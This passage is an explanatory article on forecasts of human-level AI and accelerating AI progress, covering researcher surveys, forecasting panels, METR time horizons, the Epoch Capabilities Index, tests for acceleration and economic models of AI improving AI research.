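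The surveys are therefore good evidence of what AI researchers think. They are weaker evidence of when human-level AI will arrive because, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges, AI researchers are not experts in forecasting.

The 2024 round had 1,580 respondents, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their view of advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". On at least one question, however, the forecast date moved slightly later. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that the 2024 respondents said about 2054, and that AI seems to have solved such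 a problem in September 2026, less than two years after they answered.

### Every task or every occupation

The gap between the last two columns of the table is hard to defend. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. The occupation date should therefore be the same or earlier, but in the 2023 survey it was 69 years later. Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, differences between respondents can't explain the gap.

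*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the later date to the time businesses take to adopt what machines can do. This explanation does not fit the question, because respondents were told to consider whether automation was feasible and to ignore whether anyone had adopted it.

The earlier questions are a more likely cause, though nobody has shown this. People asked about occupations had just estimated dates for particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. The phrase "every occupation" may make people think of the job that is hardest to automate, while "every task" may make them think of a list of separate exercises.

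Whether a survey asks for years or probabilities has a smaller effect on the forecasts. Some respondents estimate how many years it will take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened, and others estimate the chance that it will happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. The second group's answers consistently imply later dates.

News reports usually give only the task date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two versions and showing the range of answers, which would put the 2023 date somewhere between 2047 and 2116. The choice of wording makes about five times as much difference as the widely noted 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. The shift is still informative, because the wording stayed almost the same and both dates moved earlier, the occupation date by 48 years.

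### Panels and prediction markets

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions every month. Its experts include computer scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, and it also surveys superforecasters and the public. In April and May 2026 it asked about a commercially available system that would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

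The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The experts' median answers imply even odds of human-level AI by the late 2050s. A date of 2050 would leave out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Multiplying the medians gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These estimates are only approximate, because the medians may come from different people.

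The panel's expectations for AI have risen somewhat. Panelists rate AI on a ten-level scale of technological importance, on which electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among those who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average forecast for AI by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

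Experts and superforecasters were too cautious in their short-range forecasts. In the spring survey, they expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

LEAP's practice of asking what the panel will conclude can also confuse readers. For an early result, LEAP asked experts what share of panellists would choose a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 as the best match. Their answer, 23%, seemed to be the probability they gave to that scenario. But someone certain that progress would be moderate, and that 23% of the panel would misjudge it, would also have answered 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording after readers objected, according to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

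Forecasters who follow AI closely give earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the central estimates of prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, in the 2030s. On Metaculus, where people forecast without betting, the average estimate of the time until human-level AI fell from 50 years to five within four years, according to 80,000 Hours. But Metaculus's definition requires some robotics and not the ability to manage long projects, so AI could meet it and still be unable to do most office jobs.

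People who volunteer for forecasting exercises may also be unusually optimistic about AI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast in its 2025 survey for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. Those respondents were about right on that year's benchmarks and underestimated AI companies' revenue, so their optimism about distant dates had not made their short-term forecasts too high.

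### The chance of a threefold speed-up

Few surveys directly address whether AI progress will accelerate. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot that did, described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

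If effective compute grew tenfold a year in those six years, it grew a millionfold in total. The question would then require another millionfold increase in two years, or a thousandfold a year. The pilot used a hypothetical panel of experts judging economic value to compare models built with different algorithms, because no single benchmark covers such a wide range of ability.

The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought a sharp speed-up in physical computing power was unlikely and expected any acceleration to come mainly from improvements made after a model's initial training.

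METR then asked for the same probability assuming AI had outperformed human researchers at month-long open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' was almost unchanged at 20.5%. Success on day-long research tasks would have changed few participants' forecasts, since many already expected it by 2027. The experts in the pilot thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained doubtful.

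The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant human-level AI had arrived. Superforecasters were split on that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst effects.

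The median of the eight experts' answers lies between the fourth and fifth, so one person changing their mind could move it noticeably. The deadline is also strict, because the last period that counts begins in January 2027. Even if the whole industry were now progressing twice as fast as in 2018–2024, it would need to average three times that rate through 2027 and 2028.

### The AI Futures Project and Sentinel

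The AI Futures Project is a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In November 2026 its forecasters concluded that this will probably happen on roughly that schedule.

The main milestone in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is a superhuman AI researcher, meaning one so capable that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expected this soonest, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will likely happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

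Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's study of Anthropic, in which METR estimated that progress had doubled in speed and that AI caused about 80% of the increase. They calculated from these estimates that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They then estimated the arrival date in several ways.

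| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing share of Anthropic's research work that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in researcher uplift for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of their uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

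The dates are close together, but all five methods depend on METR's study or on Anthropic's own figures. If those overstate AI's contribution, most of the dates are too early. The last method keeps only the rare runs that match a surprising result. This makes sense if the model is basically right and its settings were wrong, but if the model leaves out something important, those runs may match by accident. Lifland and colleagues considered the matter urgent, so they published before reaching firm conclusions about why their model had failed.

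Sentinel, a group of forecasters that watches for signs of global catastrophe, similarly moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

### Forecasters who expect longer

Three months before METR's report, forecasts for automated AI research were already earlier than those in the large surveys, though mostly later than 2027. In February 2026, Kwa published a simple model, listed in METR's *Notes*, that predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

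The writer Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings on Anthropic but changed his mind within weeks. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only AI research, so its report gives no reason to change your view of whether automating that research would quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything else. People with longer timelines usually doubt that it would. AI research happens on computers, where a system can often test an idea within hours, but other fields may need data that takes much longer to collect. Tadepalli finds this argument plausible but hasn't examined it closely enough to take a side.

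He also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's speed-up. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a large part of the explanation, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive would want to give them more computing power for experiments, and by one estimate, doubling the growth rate of that computing power alone would speed up progress by about 24%.

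Tadepalli's third reason is that the gains Anthropic's staff reported seem too large. His calculations imply that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and their answers imply that they work only about 1.3 times as fast. However, they were comparing OpenAI's latest AI with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI, so their answers exclude any speedup GPT-5.2 already provided.

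Google DeepMind's recent recovery is weaker evidence. Tadepalli reasons that if having the best internal AI determined which company led, a company with weaker internal models shouldn't have caught up. But DeepMind could have caught up because of its enormous computing resources, or its unreleased models may still be behind its competitors'.

Others expect human-level AI much later because they doubt that benchmarks measure the right thing. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects human-level AI to take several decades. Both can expect similar benchmark scores next year and still disagree about how informative those scores are. Erdil's view is therefore hard to refute with another high score, and evidence about whether AI can do whole jobs would test it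 more directly.

### What shrinking timelines show

Forecast dates can move closer for reasons other than faster progress. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait on the task question fell from 38 years to 24. If researchers believed that roughly the same amount of work remained, they now expected it to go about one and a half times as fast. Progress may have sped up, or they may have underestimated its pace before. They may also have kept the same view of the pace but decided that less work remained. Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040, for example, came largely from setting a lower bar for transformative AI.

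The timing suggests that researchers were partly correcting an old error. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both appeared between those two surveys and made visible abilities that had been growing for years. From 2016 to 2022, a period that included GPT-3, the task date moved by only one year and the occupation date moved 26 years further into the future. A steady trend apparently did less to change researchers' minds than a product they could use themselves. Expanding the sample from two venues to six may also have contributed a little.

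Todd describes a clearer case of learning from evidence about the speed of progress. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he put many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and his forecasts turned out too slow. His revision reflects faster progress, but it doesn't show that AI caused the speedup.

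Forecasters who use evidence well should sometimes move their dates later, as Kokotajlo has. His median for human-level AI was 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025, and he moved it to 2028 in February 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. His group later moved its forecast for autonomous AI research back to the early 2030s, then moved it earlier again in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance by the start of 2029. He cut this to 15% after GPT-5 came out, according to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and raised it to just under 30% in 2026. These reversals make it less likely that either man is simply defending a fixed belief, but they also show how much a date can depend on the latest few measurements.

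Shared opinion probably also explains some of the shift in forecasts. Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Project's, and that group based its latest dates largely on a report from METR, where Kwa works. When both shorten their timelines, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent investigations would provide. Tadepalli suspects that people in these circles also accept evidence for short timelines more readily than evidence against them. The LEAP panel is larger and more varied, and its views had changed much less by spring 2026, but its members responded six months before METR published its report on Anthropic.

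## Benchmark trends and whether they have steepened

Many of the forecasters who moved their dates closer did so because of two measures of AI progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before. The evidence for this change is good for programming and mathematics, and the faster rate still held in November 2026. It is less clear whether the rate keeps increasing, because the data so far mostly fit a switch from one steady rate to a faster one.

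### How the ECI puts models on one scale

A benchmark can compare models only for a short time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that two weak models will both score near 0%, and two strong ones near 100%, even if one is much better than the other. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI lists scores of 35% for Claude 2 in July 2023 and 87% for Grok 4 two years later. Guessing gets about 25%, so the benchmark went from almost too hard to almost too easy in that time.

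The ECI gets around this by linking many benchmarks with a formula from item-response theory, the statistics behind many school and university exams. In its basic form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model four units above it has a 98% chance. If a is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty has an 88% chance. The ECI applies the same formula to whole benchmarks, so P becomes the expected score, and a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best match all the known scores.

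An example with invented scores shows how this connects models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 5% on a hard one, while model B scores 95% and 50%. If a is 1 for both benchmarks, B is about 2.9 units above A. A newer model, C, scores 95% on the hard benchmark, putting it another 2.9 units above B. On the easy benchmark, C would have scored 99.7%, and its gain over B would have looked about a tenth as large as B's gain over A.

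Epoch AI's scale has an arbitrary zero point and unit size, so GPT-5's score of 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% better.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's measure uses the same kind of statistics but ties the scale to human working time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure for METR's 228 software tasks. Professional software engineers make timed attempts at each task, typically about four in all, and a program checks whether each attempt succeeded. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours give two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid successes and used an expert's estimate instead.

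An AI then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

In this formula, p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, α is higher for more capable AIs, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

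With invented values of 3.6 for α and 0.6 for β, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The same curve gives a 92% chance of success on 4-minute tasks, 77% on 16-minute tasks and 23% on tasks of a little over four hours. For anyone who needs reliable work, the horizon at 80% success is more relevant, and it is only 13 minutes. The measure does not include the AI's own working time, which may be a few minutes or many hours.

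METR uses release dates only when it plots the results, not in this calculation, so the method doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian criticize several parts of the method but don't dispute the growth.

### From seven months to under four

In March 2025 METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the measurement in January 2026 with more tasks, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, compared with 14 before. Some of the new results were:

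| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

How fast the trend looks depends on where it starts and, to a lesser extent, on the tasks:

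| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is the same in both columns partly because METR reused its old results for models from before 2023. The revision made recent progress look faster because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But the doubling time since 2024 is much shorter than 7 months in both columns, so the choice of tasks can't explain the whole change.

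The speed-up was hard to see while it was happening. In August 2025, Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days so far that year, every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days before that. He had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might already have produced a horizon of eight hours, but GPT-5 had just reached a little over two hours on the original tasks. Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than in the past but not much faster. Few models set records each year, so one strong release can change these estimates by weeks.

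METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a new set of tasks, some of them far longer or more open-ended than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now do tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks they can do is doubling about every 3.6 months. This doubling time, about 110 days, is almost the same as METR's earlier figure for models released since 2024 on the original tasks, but longer than the 89 days on the revised tasks.

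A 40-hour work week is nearly three doublings above the figure for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released a year earlier, so the two sets of results roughly agree. The new figure also exceeds the 24 hours that Cotra forecast in January for the end of 2026. Her later guess of more than 100 hours, in Planned Obsolescence, looks too high so far, though METR has since changed the tasks.

### Work that needs judgement

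In the November update, METR also tested models on work that no program can score. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, an improvement on the models of a year earlier, which were clearly below it. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the staff's verdict, because a design can be promising and still not be good enough to use. Two or three ratings of this kind aren't enough to estimate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

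Earlier tests found the same kind of weakness. In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, and the model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize. The same model solved some tightly specified software tasks that no public model had solved.

Choosing what to work on and noticing that a result is misleading are large parts of research. If AI is bad at these tasks, people will have to keep doing them, which will limit how much AI research can speed up, however quickly models write code. These tests are therefore more direct evidence about an intelligence explosion than the time horizon is, but there are far fewer of them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticizes claims about AI, welcomed METR's more creative tests and said much more work was needed.

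### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most careful test of whether the trends have steepened. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indices that Epoch AI built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. A straight line on any of these scales means steady progress.

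Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. In the formulas, t is time and the other letters are numbers chosen to fit the data.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | One rate for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Bent line | One line, with a bend if the data justify it | Constant, or changes once |
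| Line with a logarithm | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Multiplies by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Because the time horizon is already on a logarithmic scale, the exponential curve in this table would mean that the horizon's doubling time keeps shrinking.

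A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, even if the extra bends only follow noise. Epoch AI therefore tested the curves on data that wasn't used to fit them. For the time horizon, it fitted each curve to the results up to January 2024, recorded its prediction errors for later models, then added the next result and repeated. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It also checked whether leaving out one result, or a tenth of the period, would change which curve performed best.

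Companies now release models more often, which could make progress look faster than it is. To account for this, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, such as using only models that set a record or filling in the days between records. The main conclusions stayed the same.

Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the time horizon and the mathematics index. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit all three measures best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

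WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting on which companies have not concentrated their reinforcement learning. But the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the speed-up is not general.

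The label "reasoning" also covers several changes. Within a few months, companies began using much more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, and their models began writing out long chains of reasoning. The study can't show which of these changes mattered most.

### A steeper line or a curve towards infinity

The case for a change of slope in 2024 is strong because three measures steepened at about the same time and the cause is known. Companies had found a new way to train models, and the models trained that way improved faster. Two straight lines, one before the change and one after, describe the trend without any further acceleration, though nobody could have drawn the second line in early 2024.

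A hyperbola is much harder to establish, because several rising curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines. Suppose a measure's slope rises to 2.5 times its old value over two years. A hyperbola matching this rise would reach infinity just under three and a half years later, while a bent line would continue at the new slope indefinitely. Over the next six months, the period Epoch AI mainly tested, the hyperbola would rise only 17% further than the line. Over a year it would rise 41% further, and over two years more than twice as far.

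Later results are therefore much more informative than a better fit to old ones. If time horizons were on a hyperbola, their doubling time should have become clearly shorter by November 2026, but METR's latest figure of 3.6 months is no shorter than its January figure for models since 2024. The change of tasks weakens this comparison, and a slowly bending curve could still fit. There may also be a second bend. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Two bends in three years would look more like continuing acceleration than one does, but they could have separate causes.

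### Whether the scale creates the bend

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores only rank models. If so, the shape of a curve of scores over time means nothing, because rescaling the scores could straighten a bend without changing the models' order.

This argument is correct about measurement, and it rules out precise claims such as "progress is 2.4 times as fast". It is less convincing as an argument that there was no bend. The ECI and time horizon scales rest on quite different assumptions, and for the bend to be an artifact, both would have to be distorted at the level that models happened to reach in 2024. However, the measures aren't independent, because the ECI includes mathematics benchmarks and much the same models set the records on all three.

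Nguyen and Fithian found a distortion in the time-horizon scale. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time people need, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

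The best models passed through most of that easy stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. METR's plot probably overstates how much they improved in those two years, so correcting it would make the progress since then look faster. The recent rate also doesn't depend on the easy stretch, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was already 60 minutes. From there to Opus 4.5, the doubling time was about 3.7 months, although the wide confidence intervals make this a rough figure.

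The human times are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set and estimated the rest, and most of the times in the November set are estimates too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data with this uncertainty included. It found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

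An error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model up or down together without changing the slope. To change the slope, the error must grow with the length of the task. If METR's estimates for week-long tasks were twice the true times, the growth from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to a work week would be 8.4 doublings instead of 9.4. That would lengthen the average doubling time by about 12%, far too little to restore the old trend.

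One such bias, which ErnestScribbler raises, is that METR may have given the harder tasks to better engineers. This can't be checked with the public data. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short for a typical engineer, and the true horizon would be growing even faster.

### Code, mathematics and training for the test

The steepening may be limited to the abilities companies train for. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for code and mathematics, and benchmarks favour these subjects for the same reason. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If companies shifted effort from other abilities to programming, benchmark trends would steepen even if overall progress had not sped up.

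One version of this objection is that models have only learned to pass the particular tests. METR's revision is some evidence against that, because 73 of the 228 tasks were new, and the estimates for recent models went up when METR added those tasks. If the models had only learned to pass the old tasks, they should have done worse on the new ones. However, the new tasks were the same kind of software work, so this doesn't show that the gains carry over to other jobs.

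Naam (2026), a writer and investor, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's time horizons carry over badly even to work inside AI companies. He used data that OpenAI and Google had published about tasks their own staff give to AI. At 80% success, the time horizon was about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the same models' ECI scores and METR's chart were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. OpenAI also reported that its models did worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

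Part of that gap probably comes from the 80% threshold. Real requests are often vague, or impossible for reasons nobody knew at the start. If more than a fifth of them can't be done as stated, an AI that completes all the others will still fall short of 80%. Test designers remove such tasks, and METR removed or rewrote tasks with confusing instructions for the January set.

A short horizon on real work could still be growing fast, so Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success lengthened far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's chart would suggest. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend, and employees may give better models harder work, which would hide some of the progress. But if the gap kept widening for another year, that would be good evidence that the benchmarks overstate how fast AI is becoming useful.

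A speed-up limited to programming and mathematics could still matter a lot for an intelligence explosion, because much of AI research is programming. It would matter less for claims that AI will soon do nearly all intellectual work.

### Too few hard tasks

As models improve, they fail fewer of METR's tasks. This makes it harder to estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, because METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. On the original tasks, the upper end of the range for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate. Doubling the number of long tasks reduced this to 2.3 times, but stronger models arrived within months. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

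Building harder tests is slow and expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA cost about $100,000 to make. Timing four engineers on one week-long task, at an assumed $100 an hour, would cost $16,000, so a hundred such tasks would cost $1.6 million, not including the cost of writing them. This is presumably why METR relies so much on estimated times.

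METR also now depends more on the companies it assesses for information. For Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests itself, including an open-ended research task and a conceptual argument task.

A shortage of hard tasks probably does not explain why the trend steepened in 2024, because the best models still failed most of the long tasks then. The shortage does make the newest results less certain, in both directions. When a model solves nearly every task, one or two more successes can lengthen its estimated time horizon by many hours. On ordinary benchmarks, scores cluster near 100% and hide further progress. If progress sped up again or slowed down in 2027, these measures might not show it for a long time.

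### A gain that may not repeat

The faster rate may also be temporary. When companies first trained reasoning models, reinforcement learning used a small part of their computing, so they could increase it very quickly. If it takes up 1% of the computing for a training run, a company can multiply it by 100 while doubling the total. After that, reinforcement learning makes up half of the run and can grow only as fast as the whole budget. If it had been growing tenfold a year, the rapid growth would last two years.

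The same could happen with the computing that models use to answer. Letting a model reason ten times as long may improve its results, but each such increase costs ten times as much as the last, and eventually it is cheaper to pay a person.

Progress shows little sign of slowing so far. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and more than two years later METR still measured a doubling time of 3.6 months. Companies may have found further improvements to the method, or they may have had more room to expand it than outsiders assumed. AI may also have begun to help enough with the research to make up for shrinking gains from the method, but the benchmark trend can't show whether this has happened.

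Even if the rate falls back, the extra progress will remain. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, the time horizon is about 11 times as long as it would have been had it doubled every 7 months. Reaching that length on the old trend would have taken another two years.

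## Economic models of AI improving AI

Economists have a model of how much AI must contribute to research before progress keeps accelerating on its own, which benchmark trends can't show. They originally developed the model to explain how human research drives growth. Each improvement to AI increases the amount of research that AI can do, but it also uses up one of the easier discoveries. Progress keeps accelerating if the extra research outweighs the added difficulty of the remaining discoveries, and otherwise it gradually slows.

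### Good's argument, premise by premise

In Chalmers's version of Good's argument, the second premise is that AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow human-level AI. He argues that people will probably create human-level AI by a method they can extend, meaning one they can improve to produce greater intelligence. For example, developers can usually improve a working learning algorithm. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to extend that method to produce geniuses.

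Chalmers bases the third premise, that far more intelligent AI will soon follow, on a "proportionality thesis": an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than its designer, AI will be about 11 times as intelligent after 25 generations. Chalmers thought 10% was too low, if anything, because a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made a huge difference to what they could design.

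This thesis is the weakest part of the argument. A designer that is 10% better may face a problem that is 20% harder, and Chalmers recognized that such diminishing returns could stop the process. The thesis also omits how long each generation takes. The economic models include both the difficulty of each improvement and the time it takes.

### How feedback speeds up or fades

The economist Charles Jones proposed the standard model in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, surveyed ways to fit it to data and applied it to software:

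growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, the amount of useful work an AI system does with a given amount of computing. E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling effort only doubles the rate of progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a team of fixed size progresses half as fast once efficiency has doubled.

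Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Replacing E with A in the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β).

The outcome depends on the ratio r = λ/β, which economists call the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research so far doubles. If r is above 1, growth gets faster as A rises, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, like the hyperbolas that von Foerster and Roodman fitted to history. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, efficiency keeps rising, but more and more slowly.

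Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the difference with two cases in which λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. With r at 0.7, β is about 1.43, so after one doubling a team of the original size would progress at 37% of its earlier speed. Because the AI team has also doubled, it progresses at 74% of the earlier speed, and the next doubling takes 41 days. With r at 3, β is one third, and a team of the original size would progress at 79% of its earlier speed. The doubled team progresses at 159% of the earlier speed, so the next doubling takes 19 days.

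| Doubling of efficiency | Days if r = 0.7 | Days if r = 1 | Days if r = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 41 | 30 | 19 |
| Third | 55 | 30 | 12 |
| Fourth | 74 | 30 | 8 |
| Fifth | 100 | 30 | 5 |
| All five | 300 | 150 | 74 |

If r is 3, the formula reaches infinity after about 12 weeks, though physical limits would reduce r before then. Nobody knows how far AI could improve beyond the first fully automated systems before reaching those limits.

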